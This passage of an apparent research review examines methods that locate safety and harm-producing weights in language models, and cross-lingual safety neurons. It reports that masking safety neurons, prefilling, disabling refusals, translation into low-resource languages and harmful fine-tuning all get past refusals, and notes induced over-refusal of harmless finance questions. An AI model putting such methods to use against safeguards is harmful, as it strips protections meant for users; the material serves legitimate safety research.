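Safety sets can overlap heavily for reasons unrelated to safety. A Wanda score depends partly on the weight's size, which is the same for every dataset, so two lists of cooking questions might well produce similar Wanda sets too. The utility sets give some idea of how much of the overlap comes from weight size.

If 60 of the 80 shared weights in the invented example are also utility weights, subtracting them leaves a core of 20 and a union of 220. The ten-way IoU then falls from 0.29 to 0.09, and the pairwise IoU from 0.67 to 0.33. They fall only because the utility weights are concentrated in the core. The IoU would not change if the subtraction removed the same share of the core as of the union.

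This makes it possible to work backwards from the published figures. If the ten-way IoU is I before the subtraction and J after it, the subtraction must have removed at least this share of the core:

1 − [J / (1 − J)] / [I / (1 − I)]

For SafeNeuron, at least 82 to 88% of the neurons on which all ten datasets agreed were also utility neurons, depending on the model. For the top 1% of weights in Llama 2 7B, with a utility set of the same size, the share is at least 66% for Wanda and at least 39% for SNIP.

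Zhao and colleagues switched off a whole SafeNeuron set, and the model lost little ability on MMLU and GSM8K. The low threshold for entering the utility set helps explain this, since a neuron can rank in the top quarter for every ordinary instruction without the model depending on it.

Li and colleagues' claim about the safety-only sets is therefore better supported than their claim about the full ones. Much of the overlap between datasets comes from general language processing, and the weights left after the subtraction vary more with the data. The ten-way figure also exaggerates this variation. If the safety-only sets from SafeNeuron are similar in size, their ten-way IoU of 0.14 to 0.19 implies an average pairwise IoU of at least about 0.33 to 0.39.

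### Different data or too little data?

Li and colleagues also added the datasets one at a time, using SafeNeuron on Llama 3 8B and removing the utility set. When they started with the method's original dataset and then added the PKU-SafeRLHF samples, the overlap seemed to settle, and the last sample lowered it by only 3.3%. When they reversed the order, adding the original dataset last lowered the overlap by 23.7%. The final value is the same either way. In the first order, the drop caused by the original dataset, which is the odd one out, came at the beginning, when the overlap was falling anyway.

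The original dataset also stood out in the experiment's pairwise comparisons, where every pair that included it had an IoU at least 0.10 lower than any pair without it. Li and colleagues compared the meaning of the datasets using a text-embedding model, which turns each query into a list of numbers. The nine PKU-SafeRLHF samples were almost identical on average (cosine close to 1), while the original dataset differed slightly. A modest change in the source of the requests was therefore enough to change which parameters were identified.

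Adding the original dataset explains only part of the low figure. If it cut the overlap by 23.7% to 0.19, the nine samples from a single source had a nine-way IoU of only about 0.25. Those samples hardly differ in meaning, so most of the shortfall from 1 must come from the chance selection of queries and from comparing so many sets at once. SafeNeuron is especially sensitive to the choice of queries because it requires a neuron to qualify for all 200. The ten-way core contains only neurons that qualified for all 2,000 queries, and it would have shrunk with more queries even if the model had one fixed safety mechanism. Larger samples might give steadier sets with SNIP or Wanda, which average over the data, but Li and colleagues kept each method's original sample size.

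NLSR on Mistral is the extreme case, with an IoU of 0.01. Different kinds of harm can hardly explain so low a value, because all ten datasets came from the same collection and contained 2,000 examples each. If Li and colleagues retrained the LoRA update for each dataset, which they do not say, a likelier cause is that LoRA's thin matrices can hold the same change in different entries. Overlap could also be overstated. LoRA normally starts matrix A from random numbers, so runs that share a seed could agree on large entries that have nothing to do with safety. The NLSR rows are therefore weak evidence both for and against overlap.

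### Harm types taken one at a time

To test the effect of subject matter directly, Li and colleagues built datasets that each contained one type of harm. They used five with SNIP and Wanda (cybercrime, drugs, national security, human trafficking and violence) and twelve with SafeNeuron, including privacy violation, copyright and white-collar crime. For every pair of datasets, they compared how similar the two were in meaning with how much the resulting parameter sets overlapped. The overlap varied more from pair to pair than it had with the mixed datasets.

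| Method | Model | Pairs | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Llama 2 7B | 10 | 0.51 to 0.55 | 0.10 to 0.13 |
| SNIP | Llama 2 13B | 10 | 0.67 to 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Wanda | Llama 2 7B and 13B | 10 each | 0.74 to 0.77 | 0.01 |
| SafeNeuron | all models tested | 66 each | 0.12 to 0.28 | 0.02 for Llama 3 8B |

With Wanda, and less certainly with SNIP, requests on similar subjects led to similar sets of parameters. The p-values overstate the evidence, because the standard test assumes that the ten pairs are independent, while each of the five datasets appears in four of them. A permutation test that shuffles the dataset labels would avoid this problem, though five labels allow only 120 orderings. For SafeNeuron, similarity in meaning accounts for at most 8% of the variation in overlap (0.28 squared). Li and colleagues suggest that its sets depend more on patterns inside the model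 than on what the queries are about. SafeNeuron's every-query rule may contribute, since it tends to discard neurons that respond only to certain subjects.

The correlations may arise because refusals about drugs and refusals about cybercrime rely on partly different weights, or because the scores pick up weights that handle the vocabulary of drugs and computers, whether or not the request is harmful. Subtracting the utility set hardly changed the correlations (from 0.53 to 0.52 for SNIP's top 1% in Llama 2 7B), but that set consists of general Alpaca instructions, which contain little about either subject and would not remove the vocabulary weights. Harmless questions about medicines and network security would have been a better control.

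### SafeLayer and its second stage

SafeLayer marks whole layers. Li and colleagues describe a first stage that feeds a model 100 harmful and 100 ordinary questions and records the internal state at each layer for the last token of each question. It then compares pairs of ordinary questions with pairs of one ordinary and one harmful question. Both kinds of pair are equally similar in the early layers, but a gap in similarity opens in the middle layers and later levels off. The layers where the gap grows are the first estimate of the safety layers.

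This stage also appeared with nine new sets of harmful questions, which gave nearly the same curves in all four models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2B and Phi-3 mini), with the gap opening and levelling off at about the same layers. The gap shows where the model's internal states begin to separate harmful from ordinary questions but, as with Wei and colleagues' attention heads, refusals do not necessarily depend on the weights there.

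The second stage tries to locate the exact boundaries of the safety layers. It multiplies all weights in a candidate run of layers by a constant and counts how many of 731 harmless but alarming-sounding questions, such as how to kill a Python process, the model refuses. It then extends the run one layer at a time and counts again. If the constant is above 1, refusals should rise as the run adds safety layers and fall once it extends past them, so the peak marks the upper boundary.

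Li and colleagues could not reproduce this. The original code for judging refusals was unavailable, so they wrote a keyword matcher and a judge based on GPT-4. The judge agreed closely with a human on 100 answers per model (Cohen's kappa was between 0.88 and 0.98, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Even so, their count of refusals for the unmodified Llama 2 did not match the published one, and for Phi-3 the boundary moved to what appeared to be the last layer.

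A different judge might explain those mismatches, but the boundary also depended on the choice of questions. When Li and colleagues kept their own judge and switched to two new sets of 731 questions from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless questions that models tend to refuse, the curves peaked at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29 in Llama 2 and at layers 13, 16 and 28 in Llama 3. They take the multiple peaks as evidence against a single unbroken run of safety layers. However, scaling many layers at once also disturbs everything else those layers do, so the peaks may reflect the search method more than the layout of safety in the model.

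### Why the sets might differ

Li and colleagues offer three explanations besides faulty methods. Safety may depend on circuitry that is spread through the model and changes with the input. There may be a safety region with no sharp boundary. Or other neurons may take over when researchers freeze the ones a method has found.

An unsharp edge fits the overlap figures well. Every method imposes a cut-off, and weights close to it will move in and out of the selected set as the data change. Larger sets usually have a smaller share of their members near the edge, which would explain why overlap rose with the cut-off percentage for both SNIP and Wanda. Anyone with the scores could check whether weights that are in one dataset's top 1% but not another's still rank in the other's top 2%. Input-dependent circuitry fits the single-category correlations, subject to the doubt about vocabulary. Compensation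 might explain why protecting a set fails, but it does not explain the low overlap, because all ten searches examined the same unmodified model and nothing had yet forced other neurons to take over.

Different sets of entries may also be able to repair a model's safety. In *NLSR*, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on film reviews with 5% harmful examples mixed in, after which 56.6% of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe. They then repaired it by copying entries from the reference model. This lowered the unsafe share to 30.1% when they chose the entries with SNIP, 31.4% with Wanda and 20.4% with their own method. Choosing entries at random lowered it to 46.1%, more than a quarter of the best method's reduction. The three deliberate selections overlapped by more than 0.6 in a test where each held 30% of the entries and chance would give 0.3.

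A parallel result concerns steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* proves that, under realistic conditions, a model's inputs and outputs do not determine a unique steering vector, because many different vectors have indistinguishable effects. The proof concerns activations, not weights, but it shows why a low index overlap need not mean that two interventions differ in any important way.

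Zhao and colleagues' removal experiment is more direct evidence. They identified their neurons using one collection of harmful queries and tested the model on three others. Switching the neurons off in Llama 2 7B raised ASR from 0% to 97% on one collection, 0% to 83% on another and 12.7% to 81.6% on the third. These figures are rough because they come from keyword matching, but neurons that reflected only the first collection would not have had such an effect on the others.

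Li and colleagues describe their work as a check on the methods' consistency, not a refutation of their demonstrated effects. They acknowledge that they used mostly English data and mid-sized models, and that IoU is a narrow measure. Their study shows that these methods, at their usual sample sizes, do not return one fixed list of weights. They did not remove the weights found with one dataset and test the model on the requests in another, so it is still unknown whether the weights that differ between datasets affect refusals.

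## From one type of harm to another

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, used one type of harmful request to look for weights that help a model write harmful answers, rather than weights that help it refuse. They then deleted the weights they found and tested the model on other types of harmful request. Deleting these weights should make a model safer, so they are the opposite of a safety set and can be called a "harm set".

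A safety-trained model can still write harmful answers if it is jailbroken, meaning that a trick or modification gets past its refusals. Orgad and colleagues studied how the weights that produce those answers are organised, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the versions of Qwen2.5 Instruct with 14 and 32 billion weights.

### The signed score

The method adapts SNIP by keeping the sign of each weight's score:

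Signed score(w) = average of w × ∂L/∂w

L is the loss on a harmful answer that the same model wrote after the researchers disabled its refusals. Setting w to zero changes L by roughly −w × ∂L/∂w. If a weight's score is negative, deleting the weight would raise the loss and make the harmful answer less likely, so the weight helps to produce that answer. A weight with a positive score makes the answer less likely. SNIP uses the absolute value of the score, so it puts both kinds of weight in the same list.

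Keeping the sign also lets scores cancel across answers, as an invented example with three weights and two harmful answers shows.

| Weight | Score on answer 1 | Score on answer 2 | Signed average | Average of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −3 | −3 | −3 | 3 |
| b | −5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| c | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The signed score selects only a, which helps with both answers. The absolute score ranks b first, although b helps with one answer and hinders the other. It ranks c second, although deleting c would make both answers more likely. The signed score thus favours weights that push the same way on every request. In a talk on the project, Orgad (2026) said that the sign was very important in practice for finding weights specific to harmful content.

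Like Wei and colleagues, Orgad and colleagues then excluded the weights that score highest on harmless Alpaca examples. For this step they used the absolute values of the scores, because a weight with a large effect on ordinary answers should be kept whether that effect is positive or negative.

They say the deletion evidence shows that the harm set is necessary for harmful answers, but not that it is sufficient. If deleting the set largely stops harmful answers, the intact model needed those weights to write them. But keeping only the harm set and zeroing every other weight makes the model collapse. Writing malware also takes grammar, programming and knowledge of computers, and the method deliberately excludes the weights for those abilities from the harm set.

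### What deletion changed

The harm sets contained about 0.0005 to 0.001% of each model's weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. Orgad and colleagues found them with AdvBench and ran their main tests on five categories from a separate collection, HEx-PHI: adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violation. The StrongREJECT classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1 for willingness and useful detail, so a vague answer scored low even if it was not a refusal.

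An intact safety-trained model would also score low if it refused. To see what the models could still write, the researchers used several jailbreaks, including starting the answer for the model (prefilling), disabling its refusals, and combining the two.

With prefilling on AdvBench requests, deleting the harm set lowered Llama's score from 0.55 to 0.04 and the 14B Qwen model's from 0.17 to 0.00. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell by 0.04 in both models, to 0.64 and 0.65 respectively. Deleting random weights of similar magnitude did not have this effect. Deleting the weights ranked just below the harm set also reduced harmful answers, but in the Qwen models many more remained for a similar loss of utility. The harm set therefore seems to have no sharp boundary, much like the safety sets.

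The effect is also smaller in some tests. In one that combined prefilling with disabled refusals, deleting the full harm set cut Llama's score only from 0.67 to 0.35.

When Orgad and colleagues used prefilling alone, the models usually broke off the harmful answer and refused. When they also disabled refusals, the models often produced incoherent text, but Llama's coherence rating on trivia questions stayed at 0.94. A control experiment suggests that the method can't isolate every ability. When the researchers targeted the weights behind TriviaQA answers, factual accuracy and harmful generation declined roughly in proportion.

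Standard tests missed an important side effect. The models became much more cautious about harmless financial questions, a subject close to requests they had learned to refuse, such as those about insider trading. Llama's refusal rate on these questions rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The 14B Qwen model still answered most of them at length, but the share of answers with an apology rose from zero to 73.0%. Some of the deleted weights therefore seem to limit refusals on related subjects as well as contribute to harmful answers.

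Deletion also did not erase the models' harmful knowledge. Further training on a small set of harmful examples partly restored their harmful answers. A judge model rated these answers less useful than those of intact models given the same training, because many had the format of a harmful answer but lacked its substance. Orgad had expected some recovery, since the method was meant to locate weights that affect a behaviour, not to make a model unlearn anything. The weights were therefore necessary only in the model as it stood, since further training could at least partly compensate for their loss.

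### Transfer between categories

Harmful requests often belong to several categories. A request for malware that steals personal data concerns both malware and privacy, so a harm set found with it might affect privacy requests only because the search included a privacy request. To test transfer from malware to privacy violation, Orgad and colleagues had a judge model label every AdvBench request with all the categories that applied. For the search, they kept the requests about malware but not privacy, and checked by hand that none involved privacy. They then tested the model on HEx-PHI's privacy requests, excluding any that involved malware. They ran a comparison only if at least 50 requests remained for the search.

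Deleting the harm set from any single category substantially reduced harmful answers in the others. For example, deleting the malware set reduced harmful answers in hate speech, physical harm and adult content. Transfer was strong for almost all pairs of categories. The test requests came from a different collection, so the effect transferred across data sources as well as categories.

Orgad and colleagues measured transfer using both prefilling and disabled refusals. This matters because deleting a harm set also makes a model refuse more, and extra refusals would look like transfer to every category. Disabling refusals only reduces that problem because, as Orgad said in the talk, they could not suppress refusal completely without badly damaging the model.

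The harm sets also shared many of the same weights. In the 14B Qwen model, the malware and physical-harm sets overlapped substantially when compared layer by layer, while the overlap between a harm set and the weights behind trivia answers was near zero. In all three models, harm sets consistently overlapped more with each other than with trivia sets. Two random sets that each contain 0.001% of the weights would share almost none of them, with an expected IoU of 0.000005.

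Trivia answers are a weak control, however, because they are short and factual, whereas many harmful answers are long sets of instructions. As in the ten-dataset comparison, harmless text on similar subjects would be a better control.

Transfer between categories could occur because the shared weights help a model to answer anything it has learned to refuse, whatever the reason, rather than because they contain a general concept of harm. The trouble with financial questions fits this explanation, and so does the finding that models without their harm sets could still recognise harmful requests.

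### Before and after safety training

Orgad and colleagues suspected that safety training makes harmful answers depend on a small set of weights that ordinary tasks don't need. They call this "mechanistic compression". To test it, they deleted harm sets of many sizes from models with and without safety training, and compared the reduction in harmful answers with the loss of accuracy on TriviaQA.

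The table gives the largest percentage reduction in the StrongREJECT score achieved without lowering TriviaQA accuracy by more than 0.05. They disabled refusals only in the models trained to follow instructions. OLMo 3 7B is an open model with a saved checkpoint from each stage of training.

| Model | Prefilling only | Prefilling, refusals disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 47.5 | not tested |
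| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 92.2 | 82.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 93.5 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 96.3 | 95.2 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 18.3 | not tested |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 65.5 | 12.2 |
| OLMo 3, after pretraining | 37.1 | not tested |
| OLMo 3, after mid-training | 46.4 | not tested |
| OLMo 3, after long-context training | 70.4 | not tested |
| OLMo 3, after supervised fine-tuning | 82.4 | 38.5 |
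| OLMo 3, after DPO | 98.0 | 83.1 |
| OLMo 3, after reinforcement learning | 99.1 | 72.8 |

Llama and OLMo fit the hypothesis. The base version of Qwen2.5 already refused 48% of the harmful requests before any deletion, so its pretraining data probably contained examples of refusals. That may explain why it looks like an exception. Mistral 7B Instruct learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training. Deleting its harm set worked fairly well under prefilling but hardly at all once the researchers disabled refusals, which suggests that deletion mostly made the model refuse more.

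The OLMo checkpoints show the same difference between supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Orgad and colleagues infer that early safety training adds refusals and that preference training then separates the parameters that produce harmful answers from the rest of the model.

That inference depends on the limit set for accuracy loss. With a limit of 10% of each model's own TriviaQA accuracy, or about 0.04 for these checkpoints, the reductions with refusals disabled were 29.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 36.6% after DPO and 29.3% after reinforcement learning. The large gap appears only when the limit rises from about 0.04 to 0.05. At 0.10 the gap is larger still, with reductions of 38.5% and 94.1%. DPO does seem to change something, but the separation is less clear than the table alone suggests. The later checkpoints have also had more training of every kind, and Orgad and colleagues acknowledge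 that only a controlled experiment could isolate the effect of safety training.

Model size seems to matter too. Among Qwen2.5 models trained to follow instructions, harmful answers could not be separated from general ability at 1.5 billion weights. At 7 billion they could be, but only with a significant loss of that ability, and the separation was clearest at 14 and 32 billion. The paper also says that different types of harm share more of the same capabilities as models grow, but this comparison measured how well those capabilities separate from general ability, not how much they are shared.

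### Writing, refusing, explaining and detecting

Orgad and colleagues also compared four abilities: writing a harmful answer, refusing a harmful request, explaining why a request is harmful, and judging whether it is harmful. They searched for the weights behind each ability, deleted them and tested the other abilities. No two sets of weights had an IoU above 0.033. Two sets of equal size with an IoU of 0.033 share 6.4% of their weights. The sets are therefore largely separate, though they overlap far more than random sets would.

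Deleting the harm set left the models with most of their ability to reason about harm. On a five-point scale, scores for Llama's explanations fell from 4.6 to 4.2, and scores for the 14B Qwen model's fell from 5.0 to 3.9. The researchers had to start the explanations themselves, because both models now refused nearly every request that mentioned something harmful, including requests to explain the danger. Llama still identified all harmful requests, but it also labelled 32% of harmless ones as harmful, up from 2%. The paper's summary that detection remains "largely preserved" therefore overstates Llama's result.

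Deleting refusal weights left the models able to write harmful answers but damaged their explanations and judgements. In Llama, the researchers could not remove harm detection without also damaging factual recall and coherence, so detection seems to rely on the same weights as general language understanding.

Refusal and harmful generation also differ in how they spread through the layers. The researchers deleted only the weights in each set that fell within a run of consecutive layers. For refusals, a run of five to seven layers, 11 to 16% of the model, was enough to match the effect of deleting the full set. For harmful answers, it took half the layers in Llama, and in the Qwen models no run they tried, up to half the layers, was enough. This supports their picture of refusal as a gate in front of a more widely distributed ability. But their refusal sets for this test came from Wei and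 colleagues' method, which selects far more weights, so a few layers of a refusal set may have contained more weights than an entire harm set.

Deleting the explanation weights from the 14B Qwen model raised its harmfulness score under prefilling from 0.17 to 0.51, even though those weights barely overlapped with the refusal set. Orgad and colleagues suggest that some explanation weights also contribute to refusal but don't rank high enough to be included in the refusal set.

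### Why the safety sets looked less stable

Li and colleagues found ten-way IoUs of 0.28 to 0.72 for most full safety sets and concluded that the sets depend on the data. Orgad and colleagues concluded that different types of harm share weights. They disagree partly because they used different standards of comparison. Li and colleagues measured their sets against a perfect IoU of 1, while Orgad and colleagues measured theirs against the near-zero overlap with trivia, so an IoU of 0.5 would be low by the first standard and high by the second.

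The behaviours also differ. Refusals read much alike whatever the request, while instructions for malware and a hateful speech have little in common, so refusal sets might be the more stable. But if a search for refusal weights also picks up weights that handle each subject's vocabulary, refusal sets would vary with the subject even when the final step to "I'm sorry" stayed the same.

The signed score could also raise overlap. It drops weights whose effects cancel out across answers, while SNIP with absolute values keeps them. These weights may be the most sensitive to the choice of requests. This is a guess, because neither study measured overlap with both signed and absolute scores on the same sets of requests.

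Set size is a less likely explanation for greater index overlap, the extent to which two sets contain the same weights. The SNIP sets in the ten-dataset comparison held at least 1% of the weights, making them at least 1,000 times larger than the harm sets. Larger SNIP sets overlapped more with one another, so if that trend extends to smaller sets, sets as small as the harm sets should have overlapped less. Size could still matter for behaviour, because a very small set may contain mostly weights with strong effects, while a large one may include many that vary between datasets but do little.

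The source of the requests may matter more. Li and colleagues combined two sources for most methods, and overlap fell when they added the second. Orgad and colleagues drew all their categories from AdvBench, so only the deletion experiments, not the comparison of harm sets, tested whether index overlap persists when the source changes.

Those experiments measure functional transfer, where changing a set of weights found in one domain alters behaviour in another. Functional transfer can differ greatly from index overlap. Suppose the malware set and the physical-harm set each contain 100 weights and share 30, giving an IoU of 0.18. Whether deleting the malware set weakens answers about physical harm depends on which weights contribute most to those answers.

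| Weights that matter | IoU | Functional transfer |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 shared weights | 0.18 | strong |
| The other 70, with a separate mechanism for each type of harm | 0.18 | weak |
| The other 70, as successive steps in one common mechanism | 0.18 | strong |

The last row is possible because a behavior can depend on two steps in sequence, so disabling either one stops it. The same model can therefore show both unstable lists of weights and strong transfer between types of harm. Zhao and colleagues' experiment had already given evidence of such transfer for refusals, since neurons found with one collection of requests affected refusals in three others.

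Orgad and colleagues also compared two ways of finding refusal weights in Llama. One produced a set about 2,600 times as large as the other's, yet deleting either set had similar effects on behaviour. They report an overlap of 0.02% and call it near zero. But because the sets differ so much in size, their IoU could not exceed 0.04% even if the larger set contained all of the smaller one. If the 0.02% is an IoU, about half of the smaller set lay inside the larger, and the similar effects may come from shared weights.

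To settle the matter, researchers would have to vary the target behaviour, the sign of the score and the set size separately in one model. They would need requests from at least two sources for each type of harm, and would compare two halves of the same category to measure how much the sets vary by chance. The most informative step would be to split the malware and physical-harm sets into the weights they share and the weights they don't, then delete equal numbers from each part. If only the shared weights affected both types of harm, they would form a common core, and the other weights in each set would vary with the data. If deleting the malware-only weights also weakened answers about physical harm, different weights would be part of the same mechanism. If it weakened only answers about malware, part of the mechanism would be specific to malware, even if the full sets transferred strongly.

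## From one language to another

Safety training relies mostly on English examples, and the refusals it produces do not carry over reliably to other languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 test on GPT-4. Translating harmful requests into languages with little training data got past GPT-4's refusals 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for languages with plenty of data.

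If each language had its own safety neurons, English training could leave the Bengali ones unchanged. If all languages used the same neurons, a Bengali request might not activate them strongly enough. Published results seem to support both accounts. Zhao and colleagues concluded that each language has its own safety neurons, with minimal overlap. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a small set that English shares with each of several other languages, and concluded that safety in those languages relies on it.

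### Little overlap between languages

SafeNeuron keeps only the neurons that matter for every harmful query. Zhao and colleagues ran it separately on queries in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese. They used Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and did not subtract a utility set. The one-sided overlap between the neurons found for two languages was typically below 30%.

This overlap is low compared with the overlap between datasets in one language. Li and colleagues' results for the same method and models imply that the sets from two of their mostly English datasets shared more than 80% of their neurons on average, if the sets were similar in size. Changing the language therefore seems to change the set much more than changing the dataset does.

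The overlap could still be high compared with chance. Random sets this small would overlap by less than 1%, so a 25% overlap would be more than 25 times the chance level.

Zhao and colleagues took the low overlap to mean that safety cannot transfer between languages, but they did not switch off one language's neurons and test the model in another. A modest overlap is compatible with either strong or weak functional transfer, as with the malware and physical-harm sets.

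### Neurons shared with English

Zhang and colleagues searched only the attention matrices, in English, Chinese, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Afrikaans and Nepali. They scored each neuron by how much the model's output changed when they switched it off, averaged over 802 harmful prompts, so a neuron could qualify without mattering for every prompt. They took the top 3% in each layer and removed any that were also in the top 3% for 1,000 ordinary prompts in the same language. More than 90% of the top neurons for ordinary prompts were also top neurons for harmful prompts, so only a small set specific to safety remained.

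The shared set for Bengali, for example, consists of the neurons in both the Bengali and the English safety-only sets. The shared set differs from language to language. Zhang and colleagues report how many neurons each language shares with English, not an IoU.

They then switched off ("masked") either a language's whole safety-only set or just the shared part, and measured ASR on two collections of translated harmful requests, AdvBench-x and MultiJail. They call the two effects "comparable", but in Qwen3 8B, masking the whole set raised ASR on AdvBench-x by 25.9 points, while masking the shared part raised it by 9.5.

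The two averages also differ in that only the first includes English, as the starting figures show. For Llama 3.1 8B on AdvBench-x, the starting averages of 30.2% with English and 34.3% without it imply an English ASR of about 5.6%, which matches the figure reported elsewhere in the paper. English might account for much of the larger rise, but not all of it. In Qwen3, even if masking had raised the English ASR to 100%, the ASR in the other six languages must still have risen by at least 13.6 points on average. The table applies the same reasoning to all four comparisons.

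| Model and test | Whole set masked, seven languages | Whole set masked, lowest possible rise without English | Shared part masked, six languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, AdvBench-x | 25.9 | 13.6 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, MultiJail | 32.6 | 22.4 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench-x | 36.8 | 27.1 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MultiJail | 36.0 | 27.0 | 5.7 |

The shared part therefore had at most 70% of the full effect in Qwen3 and at most 23% in Llama 3.1, so calling the two effects "comparable" is doubtful for Qwen3 and wrong for Llama 3.1. The shared neurons matter, since masking the same number of random neurons raised ASR by at most 1.4 points. But a fairer control would mask an equal number of the language's own unshared safety neurons. Without that control, we can't tell from these results whether a shared neuron matters more than an unshared one.

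Zhang and colleagues also trained only the English safety neurons, using refusals in several languages. Llama 3.1's average ASR on MultiJail fell from 31.5% to 2.2%. Training the same number of random neurons lowered it to 13.1%, so the choice of neurons helped, but most of the improvement did not depend on it. When they left Bengali out of the training data, the Bengali ASR still fell from 66–73% to 13–15%, which shows that safety training can transfer to a language it does not include. They did not repeat this test with random neurons, so it does not show that the English safety neurons were responsible.

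### Shared pathways

*Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, August 2026), a follow-up, makes a stronger case for sharing. The researchers looked at MLP neurons in English and nine other languages. They selected neurons that contributed to refusals but not to ordinary answers, then looked for links between neurons in neighbouring layers. They counted two neurons as linked if the pair tended to be active together more on harmful requests than on ordinary ones, or if resetting one to its ordinary level clearly changed the other. A language's links form its "safety pathways", and the shared pathways are those that also appear in English.

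Here the averages for full and shared pathways start from the same ASR, so they can be compared directly. In Llama 3.1 8B, masking the full pathways raised ASR on AdvBench-x by 28.9 points and masking the shared ones raised it by 21.3. On MultiJail the rises were 17.2 and 9.8 points. In Qwen3 8B, masking the shared pathways had the larger effect on both AdvBench-x (59.1 points against 50.2) and MultiJail (35.2 against 33.5).

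Masking part of a set had a larger effect than masking all of it, which is strange. Some of the unshared neurons may favour compliance, so masking them offsets part of the damage. Masking more neurons may also garble the answers, so that the judge finds less harmful content. The smaller gap might also be noise in the judging, since GPT-4o and Llama Guard 3 agreed on 97% of English answers but only 65% of Swahili ones.

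Miao and colleagues also report Jaccard overlaps, but these compare different search settings in Qwen3, not different languages. Most settings hardly changed the pathways. Requiring links to be more specific to harmful requests lowered the overlap with the original set to 0.41, yet ASR after masking fell only from 79.4% to 77.2%. If the stricter rule only removed links, about 59% of them could be dropped with almost no loss of effect. The effect of masking is therefore robust to the search settings, even though the exact set of links depends on them.

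Their mathematical analysis also explains why overlap is not enough for safety training to transfer. Suppose training updates only the English pathways, using English examples and examples from another language with relative weight α. For a small step of size η, the change in the other language's safety loss is approximately

ΔL_other ≈ −η (g_other · g_English + α‖g_other‖²)

Both gradients, g_other and g_English, cover only the shared pathways. The other language's safety loss falls if the two languages need similar changes to those pathways. If they need opposite changes, the first term is negative and training on English alone makes the other language less safe, even if the pathways overlap perfectly. The formula assumes that weights outside a language's own pathways hardly affect its safety loss. The masking results only partly support this assumption.

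### Harmful training in one language

Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, approached the question from the other side. They fine-tuned Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on harmful examples in a single language, and the models became much more willing to answer harmful requests in other languages as well. To find the weights responsible, they used this score:

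SIL(w) = average of |Δw × ∂L/∂w|

Δw is how far fine-tuning moved the weight, and L is the original model's loss on harmful answers in a chosen language. SNIP uses the weight's full size instead of Δw. Poppi and colleagues kept the fine-tuned model the same and changed the language of the answers to get one set per language, each containing the top 20% of weights. The table gives one-sided overlaps in percent.

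| Model | Language of fine-tuning | With each of four other languages | With ordinary instructions | Across all five languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | English | 62–91 | 36 | 46 |
| Qwen2 7B | Italian | 54–83 | 36 | 44 |
| Qwen2 7B | Chinese | 50–85 | 37 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 99 | 50 | 98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | French | 67–69 | 53 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hindi | 67–71 | 51 | 57 |

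Two random sets of this size would overlap by 20%, and five would have only 0.16% of a set in common. But chance is too low a baseline because the sets all use the same Δw, so a weight that moved a long way tends to rank high whatever the language. The overlap with ordinary instructions is a better baseline, and the overlap between languages is 14 to 54 percentage points higher.

Poppi and colleagues also tested whether the common weights affect behaviour. In Qwen2, the weights common to all five languages after English fine-tuning make up about 9% of the model. Copying their fine-tuned values into the original model raised the share of harmful answers from 0% to 31.7% in English, from 0% to 20.0% in Chinese and from 9.0% to 29.8% in Bengali. The fully fine-tuned model reached 50.8%, 48.6% and 40.0%. In a version of Llama 3.1 adapted to Turkish, the same kind of change raised the share in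 Turkish from 2.9% to 19.4%, although the researchers had not used Turkish to find the weights.

This is good evidence of functional transfer between languages, though it does not show that refusals normally depend on these weights. In the four-weight model, harmful training could raise d and end refusals in every language without changing a or b. Overlap also poorly predicted the size of the effect. Qwen2 fine-tuned on Chinese gave more harmful answers in English than in Chinese, even though the English set overlapped with the Chinese one by only 70%.

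### Safety mixed with language identity

Some of the difference between languages may come from neurons that identify or produce the language. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) studied this in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, using sparse autoencoders on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as combinations of learned directions, called features, with only a few active at a time. For each layer and each of eight languages, the researchers chose the five features that best predicted a harmful answer and the five that best predicted a harmless one.

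In the early layers, different languages shared almost none of these features (average IoUs were at most 0.096). Sharing rose sharply in the middle layers. The models diverged in the later layers, where the IoU for features that predicted harmful answers reached 0.52 between Arabic and Russian in Qwen2.5 but did not exceed 0.08 for any pair in Llama.

English shared the fewest features with other languages in the late layers of all three models. In Llama, its IoU with any other language was at most 0.033, which amounts to sharing one feature out of five in three of the ten late layers and none in the other seven. This fits poorly with the idea that refusal in other languages depends on refusal in English. However, if a model gives few harmful answers in English, the English features are chosen from fewer examples, which makes the choice less reliable. The features are also directions in the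 activations, so they could differ between languages even where the same weights produce them.

Upadhyaya and Sikdar intervened at one layer, removing features that predicted harmless answers in Vietnamese and replacing the Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones. Harmful answers fell by 2 to 6 points. Llama kept writing in Vietnamese, but in Qwen2.5 the share of lines in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points. A search for safety features in one language can therefore also find parts of the model that control which language it writes in. Those parts would lower the overlap between languages even if the model decided to refuse in the same way in all of them.

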